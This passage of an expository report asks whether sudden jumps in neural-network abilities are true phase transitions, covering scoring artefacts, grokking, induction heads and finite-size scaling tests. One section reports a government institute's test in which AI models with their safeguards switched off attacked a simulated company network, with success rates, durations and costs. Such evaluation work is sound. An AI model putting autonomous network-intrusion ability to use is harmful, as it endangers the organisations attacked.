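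exp(−L(c/N)^a)

With a = 0.9 and a suitable value for the other adjustable number, this formula gives 1%, 10% and 80% for the three addition models, very close to the reported scores. A curve with no special point therefore fits the best-known jump, although fitting two adjustable numbers to three data points is only a weak test. The exponent is surprisingly high, because it means the loss on addition fell almost in proportion to the increase in size, whereas the overall loss of language models falls much more slowly. The scoring rule explains why the scores looked abrupt, but not why addition improved so much faster than prediction in general.

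The formula also allows a rough version of the physicist's test for a phase transition, in which a change has to get sharper as the system grows. This version treats the length of the answer, L, as the system size. Increasing L has the same effect as increasing c. It shifts the accuracy curve towards larger models but doesn't change its shape when plotted against the logarithm of model size. If a is 1, going from 10% to 90% accuracy always takes a 22-fold increase in parameters, whether the answer has one symbol or fifty. The rise fails the test because it comes later for longer answers but doesn't get sharper.

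Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors in different symbols are not really independent. They also say that the earlier reports of emergent abilities may have been an illusion, but that their paper does not show that language models cannot have such abilities.

### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

Berti and colleagues think the 2023 paper claimed too much. They point out that counting wrong symbols is an odd way to grade arithmetic, since an answer of 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. This is a fair objection to using the measure as a grade. It matters less for judging whether the model's outputs change gradually, because a model that gets three of four digits right has clearly learned something that a model producing random digits has not.

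Their stronger point is that some jumps remain even when the scoring gives partial credit. They list several tasks from Wei and colleagues' data where this happens, including converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling and translating French into English. But BLEU, the usual score for translation, rewards matching runs of up to four words, so it can also make a gradual gain look more sudden.

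Du and colleagues (2024), whose work the survey describes, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On four of their twelve benchmarks, including school mathematics problems and the exam questions mentioned above, scores stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a threshold, and then rose. This threshold was about the same for all three model sizes. On two of the benchmarks, they also measured the probability each model assigned to the right answer, and the rise still appeared.

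If this holds generally, loss is a better control parameter than size, and two models with the same loss should have the same abilities. This is a testable determination rule of the kind Davies and Russell wanted. But Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elhady and others in which two models had matching losses but very different abilities when the training and test material came from different distributions. Loss may determine ability only among models trained on similar text. A loss threshold by itself also gives no advance warning of an ability, because someone has to train a model that crosses the threshold to find out where it is.

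Gu and colleagues (2025) found the clearest case of a sharp change with model size. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of ordinary web text and varied either the size of the model or the share of biographies. A model learned almost nothing about the invented people when the share was below a critical value, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, but it learned many of the facts once the share was above that value. The change also appeared in the loss, so it did not depend on an all-or-nothing score.

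Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses it for whatever reduces the loss most. As long as common patterns in the web text reduce the loss more per unit of capacity than rare facts do, the model learns none of those facts. A bigger model has capacity left over after learning the patterns, so it begins to learn the facts too. This explanation meets several of the demands from earlier sections because it specifies a control parameter, a measured quantity and a mechanism inside the target itself. The change would be closer to a phase transition in the physicist's sense if it also became sharper as, say, the number of biographies grew. The explanation concerns memorised facts, and reasoning skills may not compete for capacity in the same way.

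### One size, many outcomes

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model at each size, because large models are too expensive to train twice. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on counting and addition tasks, varying only the random starting point. Near the size where the ability seemed to appear, the networks fell into two groups, one that had mostly learned the task and one that had mostly failed.

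To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a successful network scores 95%, a failed one scores 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily over five network sizes.

| Size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | either |
| 4 | 70% | 68% | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The average score rises smoothly with network size, but a researcher who trains one network per size sees only scores of 5% and 95%. In about 57% of such series, the scores switch once from low to high and stay there, which looks exactly like an emergent ability. The switch could come at any of the four steps between sizes. Each network really did succeed or fail, but the probability of success rose gradually.

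Both groups also appeared under continuous measures, so the scoring rule didn't create them. Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in a less direct experiment on language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in which they reset part of the model and continued its training 80 times.

A physicist would expect two distinct outcomes at the same model size if models behave like small systems near a first-order transition, where either state can occur over a range of conditions. But one would also expect two outcomes if training sometimes gets stuck, as the next section discusses. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the range of model sizes with mixed outcomes narrows as some separate measure of system size increases.

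Sun and Wang (2025) studied two sets of finished models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. Average performance showed no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks covered. Berti and colleagues present this as a complementary critique of the usual account. The result is good evidence that size alone doesn't determine when an ability appears. It is weaker evidence that individual families of models improve gradually, because averaging over families that jump at different sizes would also give a gradual curve.

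Researchers continue to report phase transitions from much less data. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, compares the internal activity of Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters as they reason about problems in four subjects. (This is Samuel Anderson, not the physicist who wrote "More Is Different".) For law, the number of independent directions needed to describe most of that activity fell from 501 to 274. For mathematics it stayed at 501, and for science it barely changed. Anderson says that legal reasoning "crystallises" while science and mathematics stay "liquid", but two sizes are too few to show that a change was sudden. The two models also came from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so they differed in more than size.

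### Emergence without a jump

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that even if all these jumps were real, they would not amount to emergence as physicists understand it. In physics, the paper argues, emergence means that a large system allows a new and simpler description, one that predicts its behaviour without following all its parts. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its density, pressure and velocity without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense does not require an abrupt change, and McKenzie likewise treats novelty alone as its defining feature.

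By this standard, a graph of test scores is the wrong kind of evidence because it doesn't show how the network produces its answers. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that doesn't work until a programmer adds the last piece. Its performance then jumps from zero to perfect, but nobody would call the result emergent.

They are more interested in OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. That would be a simpler description inside the network, and it formed without the network getting any larger. Even this evidence is disputed, because a later study suggested that the "representation" was really a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

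Krakauer and colleagues also contrast two sources of order. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex behaviour arises from many simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules, as in a crystal or a fluid. In "knowledge-in" emergence, which they see in organisms, brains, economies and language models, much of the structure comes from a complex environment. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model individually to fit an enormous amount of human writing, so a new ability may reflect the text more than anything the parts do by themselves.

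Whether this difference is critical depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A language model can still have emergent properties or sharp transitions. Krakauer and colleagues' own examples of knowledge-in emergence include bird flocks, insects' chemical trails, and Hopfield-type memory networks. A Hopfield network gets all its patterns from outside, yet its recall still fails abruptly.

But the difference is critical to a more ambitious argument, that large collections of simple parts organise themselves, so larger models will gain new abilities on their own. In the physical cases, that conclusion depends on what the parts do when no one adjusts them individually. The difference also undermines attempts to borrow numbers from physics. Physicists could calculate Hopfield's limit because they assumed random, independent patterns. Human writing is neither random nor independent, and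 no one has described its structure well enough to do the same calculation for a language model.

Another of their objections, which is harder to answer, is that temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines its parameters, its training text and the computing power used to train it. Changing all three together is a bit like heating a material while altering its composition. Gu and colleagues avoided the problem by changing one thing at a time, but developers seldom do this when they build a new model.

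### A simulated network in December 2026

A recent result looks much more abrupt than the one for three-digit addition. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, asked three OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network after switching off their safeguards against such use. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

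The small samples make these figures slightly uncertain. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts. If Sol also had twelve attempts, a true success rate of 22% would give it about the same chance of failing every time. A cautious reading is therefore that the success rate rose from below about 22% to above about 78%, which is still a very large increase. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

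The scoring rule is an obvious possible explanation, because the published scores count only complete successes. Results on the institute's earlier and easier network, The Last Ones, show how much this can matter. The AI Security Institute recorded how many of the network's 32 steps each model completed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview was moderately better by average steps, but a score that counts only complete successes would show it as the only one of the two able to do the task.

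The formula for symbols in a sum doesn't fit these steps well, though. If all 32 steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 21% of its attempts, and one averaging 22 would finish about 46%. The two models with those averages finished fewer. With only ten attempts per model, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a few difficult steps stopped most attempts. If so, the final score would depend mainly on the skill those steps need and less on the length of the task.

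Other tests of the same two generations found large but less extreme gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, found that the success rate on one set of challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at medium and from 17% to 39% at hard. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. On another test, the average rose from 27% to 59%. Averaging over many challenges of different difficulty smooths out jumps on individual challenges, whereas any jump is fully visible in a test on a single network.

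The scoring rule therefore probably accounts for part of the change from no successes to complete success, alongside a large improvement in skill. Measuring how large a part would require step-by-step scores for all three models on the new network. The other explanations are harder to apply. The twelve attempts all used one finished model, so they don't show how much separately trained models would vary. Testing for thresholds in size or loss would require measuring both in models that differ in little else. The test compared three products, and their scores alone cannot show a phase transition.

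### Sharp, predictable and important

Whether a change was sharp, whether anyone could have predicted it and whether it matters are separate questions, though people who argue about emergent abilities often treat them as one. The storage limit of Hopfield's network is sharp, but physicists can calculate it in advance. A smooth change can surprise everyone if nobody measured the right thing or if the forecast was slightly off.

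Long tasks make such surprises more likely. Suppose a task has 32 steps and one mistake ruins the attempt. A forecaster expects the next model to get each step right 95% of the time, and the true figure turns out to be 98%. Most people would call that a good forecast, but it implies a 19% success rate on the whole task, and the model would achieve 52%. At 99% per step, it would achieve 72%. A smooth trend in the underlying skill helps predict success on the task only if the forecast is precise enough and the forecaster knows how success depends on that skill.

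The institute was surprised. Constantin quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and Thesis9 reports that the institute repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. This shows that the forecasts were poor or that the models improved unusually fast, but not that anything inside the models changed abruptly. Partial scores might have given some warning, as step counts did on the earlier network, where they showed Opus 4.6 getting halfway through a task it never completed.

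The all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a company is little reassured to learn that an intruder's skill improved gradually. After the December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. That advice applies whether the jump came from the network's internal workings or from many small improvements multiplied together.

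Once pass rates reach 100%, they can also hide important changes. Both Astra models succeeded every time, but GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It is less certain how much either result matters for a real company, because no security team was watching the simulated network.

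## Does training a network involve phase transitions in the physicist's sense?

Researchers study what happens inside a network as it learns by saving copies of it during training and measuring how each copy differs from the one before. Comparing finished models cannot show this. Two of the changes they have found are sudden enough to compare with freezing or melting.

### Grokking and induction heads

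Experiments on grokking usually involve modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, for example, 50 + 60 = 13, and there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. In such experiments, the network gets the training sums right long before the test sums. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks, each on half of the 9,409 sums, and tested them on the rest. All 30 reached 99% accuracy on the test sums between the 170th and the 182nd pass through the training sums.

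Researchers usually explain this as a competition between two solutions. The network can memorise each sum, or it can learn a general method. For example, it can represent numbers as angles on a circle, so that adding the angles adds the numbers and wraps the total around after a full turn. The general method gives the same answers with smaller parameters, so it is gradually favoured by weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters that most of these experiments use.

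The other sudden change happens in language models, when they form induction heads, which are parts of the model that continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head finds the word that followed it last time and makes "Dursley" more probable. To do this, it relies on another head in an earlier layer, which marks each word with the word before it. The induction head then finds the earlier word whose mark matches the current word.

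Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked these heads in 34 models. They measured how much a model gained from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token (a word or word-piece) with its loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15, so the model typically gave the right token at most 1.16 times as much probability at the later position. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the difference rose to about 0.4, a factor of 1.5, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was large enough to leave a bump in the overall loss. The researchers tentatively compared the change to melting ice.

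The researchers also had evidence that induction heads caused the improvement. Ordinary one-layer models never formed these heads and never improved much. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough to form them, one-layer models improved too, and deeper ones improved earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the heads took away almost all the benefit the models got from earlier text. The evidence for large models was weaker, because the researchers had not removed heads from them and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training.

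### Why a steep curve is not enough

Training can produce a curve that looks like grokking, with a long plateau followed by a sudden rise, even in a system far too simple to have phases. One example is a network with two parameters, a and b, that multiplies its input by a × b and has to learn to return the input unchanged. The right product is 1, and both parameters start out small and equal. Each changes at a rate proportional to the other, so at first both barely move. If the product starts at 0.001, it takes 4.7 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 4.4 to reach 0.9. If it starts at a millionth, it takes 11.6 units to reach 0.1, but the rise from there to 0.9 still takes only 4.4.

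Induction heads may have something in common with this example. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified model on a minimal task. They proved that training moves the model's parameters in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these account for how the induction head forms. The time it takes to form grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

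A steep curve at one system size could come from either a phase transition or a crossover, as it could for the magnet, even when the system has many interacting parts. Researchers therefore have to compare several sizes to tell which it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that grokking experiments usually have no built-in infinite limit, so researchers have to specify one.

### How physicists test for a transition

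The test, called finite-size scaling, has several steps:

1. Choose a control parameter, an order parameter and a measure of system size.
2. Measure the order parameter many times at each size and each value of the control parameter.
3. Check that the change gets sharper as the system grows.
4. Check that the curves for different sizes cross at one point.
5. Check that fluctuations near that point keep growing with size.

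Physicists usually look for the crossing in a quantity called the Binder cumulant. If m is the order parameter and ⟨ ⟩ stands for an average over many measurements, it is

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

In a hot magnet, m follows a bell curve centered on zero, so ⟨m⁴⟩ is about three times ⟨m²⟩² and U is close to 0. In a cold magnet, m is close to either +m₀ or −m₀, so ⟨m⁴⟩ is about equal to ⟨m²⟩² and U is close to 2/3. U gets closer to these values as the magnet gets larger, so a larger magnet has a lower U than a smaller one above the critical temperature and a higher U below it. The curves of U against temperature for magnets of different sizes therefore cross near the critical temperature.

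We can try the fluctuation test on the simple magnet from the beginning of this report, in which every spin pulls equally on every other. At the critical temperature, the variance of m times the number of spins is about 12 for 100 spins and about 120 for 10,000, and it grows without limit as more spins are added. In the weak outside field that turned the transition into a crossover, it levels off at about 10.

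However, passing the test over a limited range of sizes is not conclusive. If the outside field is a hundred times weaker, the fluctuations keep growing until the magnet has tens of thousands of spins. Someone who studied only magnets of up to a thousand spins would see every sign of a true transition.

### A finite-size test of grokking

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied these steps to modular addition. They used the prime modulus p as the system size and the fraction of all p² sums that the network trains on as the control parameter. They kept the network the same throughout, a small two-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models).

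Their order parameter measures the network's internal activity instead of its answers. They recorded the activity on sums left out of training and found the independent directions in which it varied. They divided the variance in the top five directions by the variance in all the others and took the natural logarithm. If the top five hold 80% of the variance, the result is ln 4, or about 1.4, and if they hold 99%, it is about 4.6. The order parameter is high when activity is concentrated in a few patterns, as earlier work suggests happens when a network learns the general method.

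They ran a broad sweep and then a closer one around the apparent threshold, with 50 networks for each combination of modulus and training fraction.

| | Broad sweep | Closer sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Moduli | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 15% to 80% | 11, from 36% to 46% |
| Networks trained on addition | 6,500 | 3,300 |
| Where the curves cross | 39% | 42% |
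| Spread of the crossings | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Advantage of unlimited growth over levelling off | 11.4 | 16.8 |

The change sharpened as the modulus grew, and within each sweep the crossing point showed no significant drift. The last row uses a standard score called AIC to compare two formulas for the fluctuations, one that grows without limit and one that levels off. The first scored better by 16.8. If each modulus supplied one data point, the formula that levels off had about 16 times the squared error. This is strong evidence against that formula. But the largest modulus is less than eight times the smallest, so a crossover that levels off only at much larger moduli could still fit the data.

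A magnet's up-down symmetry gives its order parameter a natural zero. Bi and colleagues point out that their order parameter has no such symmetry, so they call their version of the Binder cumulant "Binder-like" and rely on where its curves cross instead of on the values 0 and 2/3.

The researchers do not claim to know whether the transition is continuous or first-order. At a first-order transition, some networks should be in one state and some in the other, which can push U below zero. In the closer sweep, U fell below zero at the two largest moduli, but the networks formed one group instead of two. The researchers also make no claim about critical exponents or universality, because their estimates of one exponent varied sixfold depending on which two sizes they compared. Subtraction and multiplication showed similar signs of a transition in the broad sweep, at somewhat different training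 fractions.

The study also leaves open why grokking happens suddenly after a long delay, which is what made it famous. Bi and colleagues varied the amount of data and measured the order parameter late in training. A sharp threshold in the amount of data needed to learn the general method would not explain why a single network switches to that method so quickly during training.

### Can a modulus stand in for physical size?

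A physicist enlarges a magnet by adding spins, its interacting parts. Bi and colleagues instead enlarged the problem and kept the network fixed. They argue that changing the network's width or depth would produce a different kind of model each time, whereas a larger prime modulus gives a bigger version of the same task.

Other work has also defined size by a property of the problem. In random logic puzzles, the size is the number of variables, and mathematicians have proved that this leads to a true threshold. Lavie and colleagues used the length of the text, multiplied by a scaling factor. In both cases, theory explains why the change sharpens as the chosen quantity grows, but nobody has shown this for the modulus. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that if the modulus grew without limit, a network of fixed size would eventually be too small for the task. The network would therefore have to grow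 too, at a rate nobody has specified.

Some networks with large moduli may have counted as failures because they ran out of training time. Each network trained for at most 40,000 steps of up to 512 sums. At the 42% threshold, that allows about 2,200 passes through the training sums when the modulus is 149, but only about 310 when it is 397. Doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the threshold moves would test whether the time limit affected the results.

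The modulus therefore seems a reasonable choice for finding out whether the change sharpens over the range tested. It is a weaker basis for conclusions about an infinitely large system, and the strict definition of a phase transition depends on how such a system behaves.

### Renormalising a network

Chen and colleagues went further and tried to calculate critical exponents by blurring out a network's small-scale detail, as physicists do with magnets. They treated the 500 units in the network's middle layer as spins. Unlike spins in a crystal, these units have no positions, so the researchers arranged them in a line with strongly interacting units close together. They then merged neighbours in pairs and measured how the interactions changed. Their control parameters were training time, which replaced temperature, and the strength of weight decay, which replaced an external field. The order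 parameter was the sum of the squared parameters.

One merging step multiplies small differences by about 1.62 in one direction and 1.57 in another. The paper calculates five exponents from these two numbers and compares them with values fitted directly to the training runs.

| Exponent | What it describes | From merging | Fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Variation in the loss | 0.556 | 0.549 |
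| β | The order parameter | 0.503 | 0.545 |
| γ | Variation in the order parameter | 0.438 | 0.480 |
| ν | Sharpening with size | 1.444 | 1.400 |
| δ | Response to weight decay | 1.870 | 2.001 |

The values agree to within 10%, but not every step in the comparison between the network and the magnet is secure. The five calculated values all come from the same two numbers, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. The direct fits also use different stretches of training, and the fit for β covers times 24% to 77% later than the supposed critical point, although exponents should hold only close to it. The location of that point is also unclear, because variation in the order parameter peaked at pass 118, while test accuracy rose fastest at pass 145.

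The line of units is also less like a row of spins than it sounds. The closest pairs interact only about twice as strongly as the most distant ones, so almost all the units are effectively close to one another. Chen and colleagues show that the pattern disappears when they put the units in random order. A stricter control would shuffle the interactions themselves and then arrange the units again, because placing strongly interacting pairs together might produce some pattern even from noise.

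They also took the modulus as the system size, although their chain is made of units, not numbers. They base this step on the hypotheses that changing the modulus obeys the same scaling as merging units and that differences between runs follow that scaling too. Another 350 runs over seven moduli supported both hypotheses, because curves from different moduli fell close to a single curve once rescaled. But a larger modulus also gives each network more training sums, so random training sets resemble each other more, and ordinary averaging could account for some of the reduced variation between runs.

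### First-order, critical or glassy?

Other researchers have described grokking using ideas from different areas of physics. Bi and colleagues contrast three accounts that make different predictions about networks near the threshold.

| Account | What networks near the threshold should do | What Bi and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| First-order transition | Split into two groups | U below zero at the largest moduli, but only one group |
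| Critical, or continuous, transition | Form one group, with fluctuations that grow with size | One group with growing fluctuations, but no reliable exponents |
| Glass | Change slowly, with results that depend on how long one waits | A shared crossing point, which slow change alone would not explain |

The first-order account comes from a calculation by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel for very wide two-layer networks, and the critical account comes partly from solvable models by Žunkovič and Ilievski. Both accounts could be right about different systems, just as Lavie and colleagues found both kinds of transition in slightly different networks. The limit on training steps makes the glassy account harder to dismiss than it looks from the table.

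The accounts differ even on what to measure. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) uses the overall size of the weights as a control parameter, which sets how long the delay lasts, while Chen and colleagues use essentially the same quantity as their order parameter.

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, uses network size as the system size. Wang disturbs the training updates and counts how many parameters each disturbance reaches. An exponent, D, describes how the largest of these cascades grows with network size. When networks learn the logical function XOR, D rises from 0.90 to 1.20. But XOR has only four cases, and the networks are trained and tested on the same four, so this isn't grokking in the usual sense. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports that D instead falls from 1.12 to 0.92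 at grokking. If a move past 1 in either direction counts as support, researchers need to specify in advance which direction the theory predicts.

### Transitions in solvable networks

In some simple networks, researchers can derive a transition from the equations instead of inferring it from noisy curves. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) studies networks whose units only multiply and add, with the strength of weight decay as the control parameter.

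A stripped-down version shows how the number of layers matters. Suppose the network has to learn one pattern of strength 1, and s is the strength it has learned. Its error is (1 − s)². With one hidden layer, s is the product of two parameters. The smallest parameters that produce it are both √s, so the sum of their squares is 2s. If β is the strength of weight decay, training has to minimise

(1 − s)² + 2βs

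The best value is s = 1 − β, which falls steadily to zero as β rises to 1 and stays there. The curve has a corner at β = 1, like the magnet's at its critical temperature, so the transition is continuous. With two hidden layers, s is the product of three parameters, each equal to the cube root of s, and the quantity to minimise is

(1 − s)² + 3βs^(2/3)

Now s = 0 is always a local minimum, because near zero the penalty rises more steeply than the error falls. As β passes about 0.40, s = 0 becomes the lower of two minima and the best s jumps from 0.5 to 0, which is a first-order transition. When the data contain several patterns of different strengths, Ladewig and colleagues find a series of such transitions, one for each pattern.

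These changes are perfectly sharp, even though the network has only two or three parameters, because the calculation leaves out noise. It is as if the network were at absolute zero, where a system sits in its lowest-energy state. This is consistent with the rule that finite magnets have smooth curves, which applies when heat makes the spins fluctuate. Random variation in training would blur the changes.

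Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, found similar jumps in a more realistic network that recognises handwritten digits. As they increased weight decay, the network's error rose in five pronounced jumps, each affecting how well it recognised particular digits. Three networks that started from different solutions gave indistinguishable curves. The main experiment used only one network size, so it doesn't test whether the jumps sharpen with size, but the calculation gives a reason to expect jumps. Developers normally keep weight decay fixed while a network learns, so neither result describes a sudden change during an ordinary training run.

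### Ideal learners and real training

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, derives transitions as the amount of data changes. It describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which doesn't search for a single good setting of the parameters. It considers every setting at once and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, apply the theory to grokking. For a group of similar solutions, the free energy after n examples is approximately

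F = nL + c log n

where L is the average loss and c measures complexity. The group with the lowest free energy gets the most weight.

The first term is the total loss on the data. The second reflects how precisely the parameters have to be set. Suppose a fraction ε^c of nearby settings have a loss within ε of the best one. With n examples, the learner can tell settings apart when their losses differ by about 1/n, so about (1/n)^c of them remain acceptable. The negative logarithm of that fraction is c log n. In a standard statistical model, c is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it is usually lower, because many changes to the parameters have little or no effect on the output.

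Take a simple solution with L = 0.02 and c = 10, and a complex one with L = 0.01 and c = 50. (Here log means the natural logarithm.)

| Examples n | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 292 | 561 | Simple |
| 40,000 | 906 | 930 | Simple |
| 45,000 | 1,007 | 986 | Complex |
| 100,000 | 2,115 | 1,576 | Complex |

The two solutions have equal F when 0.01n = 40 log n, near n = 42,600. The odds between them depend on the exponential of the difference in F, so they go from ten to one for the simple solution to ten to one for the complex one within about 500 examples, or 1.2% of n. If both complexities are ten times larger, the switch moves to about 527,000 examples but still takes about 500, or 0.1% of n. In this ideal case, the change is first-order and gets sharper relative to n as the problem grows.

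Cullen and colleagues warn against reading n as training time. In a grokking experiment, the network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. The memorising and general solutions also both fit the training data almost perfectly, so their values of L are nearly equal. Ignoring smaller terms that the formula leaves out, the difference in c then favours the simpler, general solution at every n, so an ideal learner would have no reason to memorise first. The theory can explain why the general solution is better, but the delay has to come from how training moves through the possible settings.

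Gradient training follows a single path downhill from a random start. It can settle in a worse solution and stay there if leaving would mean going uphill. Cullen and colleagues note that a noisy version of training can sometimes approximate a Bayesian learner, but someone has to show that the approximation holds for a particular network. They calculate c exactly for some small networks and find that estimates of it during training track the onset of grokking. For most networks, c is hard to measure. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls the measurement "extremely non-trivial" and relies on random sampling to estimate c.

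### A dictionary between physics and deep learning

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, collect many such correspondences in a dictionary. One of them, between the randomness of training and temperature, comes up again in the section on thermodynamics. Some of the entries below are better established than others.

| In deep learning | In physics | Caveat |
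|---|---|---|
| Loss | Energy | The loss depends on the data and can change with the training procedure |
| A very large number of parameters | An infinitely large system | Real networks are finite, and theories of infinitely wide ones can miss important effects |
| Just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly | The point of a phase transition | Exact in some simple models, incomplete for deep networks |
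| The change from relying on initial features to learning new ones | A crossover resembling the loss of a symmetry | Whether it is sharp depends on the model |

The third entry is the best supported. When a linear model with d parameters is fitted to 1,000 noisy examples with random inputs, the average test error due to noise is d/(999 − d) times the variance of the noise. This multiple is about 1 for 500 parameters, 9 for 900 and 110 for 990. Beyond 1,000 parameters, the error comes down again. The critical point follows from the mathematics of the learning problem, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the comparison with physics.

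Some researchers explain the delay in grokking by the change described in the last entry, in which a network first relies on the random features it started with and only later develops useful ones. On Huang and Deng's account, that explanation could be correct even if there is no sharp transition. They also say that physicists don't yet have a unified account of modern language models, and they list as an open question whether different designs share the same transitions. A researcher can use the dictionary to decide what to measure in a network, but a matching term doesn't show that the network behaves like the physical system.

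### From small networks to large language models

Several of the conditions that produce grokking in modular arithmetic are unusual. The network sees the same few thousand sums hundreds of times, and there is one exact rule to find. Language models see most of their text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise it all and then find a better solution much later. Their text also contains a vast number of patterns, few of them exact. Some narrow skills may still develop as modular addition does, but we can't tell which from experiments on sums.

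Induction heads are better evidence about language models because researchers have observed them directly in those models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also links their formation to a sudden drop in loss in small transformers trained on a simpler task. But a sudden change that occurs in many models need not be a phase transition. Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads form over roughly the same period of training, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, in models of different sizes. If model size is the right measure of system size, a period that doesn't shorten as models grow suggests a crossover, although 15 snapshots are too few to be sure that it doesn't shorten in the largest models.

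Bi and colleagues trained 9,800 networks to test one kind of sum. Doing that with the largest language models would be too expensive, but researchers could run a similar test for induction heads on small ones. They could use the length of the text as the system size, because Muşat and colleagues' result suggests that the heads should appear four times as late when the text is twice as long. They would then divide training time by the square of the length and check whether the rise becomes steeper on that scale as the text gets longer.

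## Do power laws show that brains and AI systems sit at a critical point?

Testing whether a change sharpens with size can take thousands of training runs, while a power law is much easier to find. Event sizes follow a power law if doubling the size always reduces the frequency by the same factor, for example to about a third, whether the events involve ten neurons or ten thousand. Magnets and fluids show power laws at their critical points because fluctuations there have no typical size. Brains and language models show power laws too. Some scientists conclude that they also sit at a critical point, and that this is why they work so well.

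The argument is invalid as it stands because, even if every critical system shows power laws, other systems might too. Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, recall the old example of a monkey typing at random. If the keyboard has 26 letters and a space bar, each extra letter makes any particular word 27 times rarer but multiplies the number of possible words by 26. Across many words, frequency is therefore roughly inversely proportional to rank, much as in real books, although the monkey's typing is not at a critical point.

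One could repair the argument by showing that critical systems are much more likely than others to produce the evidence. If every critical system showed a power law but 80% of comparable non-critical systems did too, finding one would raise the odds of criticality by only a quarter. If only 5% did, it would raise the odds twentyfold. The claim that critical systems work well needs separate evidence that moving a system away from its critical point in either direction worsens its performance.

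### Avalanches in slices of rat brain

The argument that brains sit at a critical point began with the branching process from Huberman and Hogg's models. Each event triggers k more on average, and when k is below 1, the total number of events averages 1/(1 − k). Individual totals vary widely around that average. The table shows how often they get large if each event triggers others independently and at random.

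| k | Average total | Chance of more than 100 events | Chance of more than 10,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 1 | infinite | 8% | 0.8% |

At k = 1, the number of cascades of size s is proportional to s^(−3/2), and the number that last for T steps is proportional to T^(−2). At k = 0.99, the sizes follow nearly the same law up to thousands of events, and the number of larger cascades then falls off quickly. Someone who observes only small cascades will therefore find it hard to tell k = 0.99 from k = 1.

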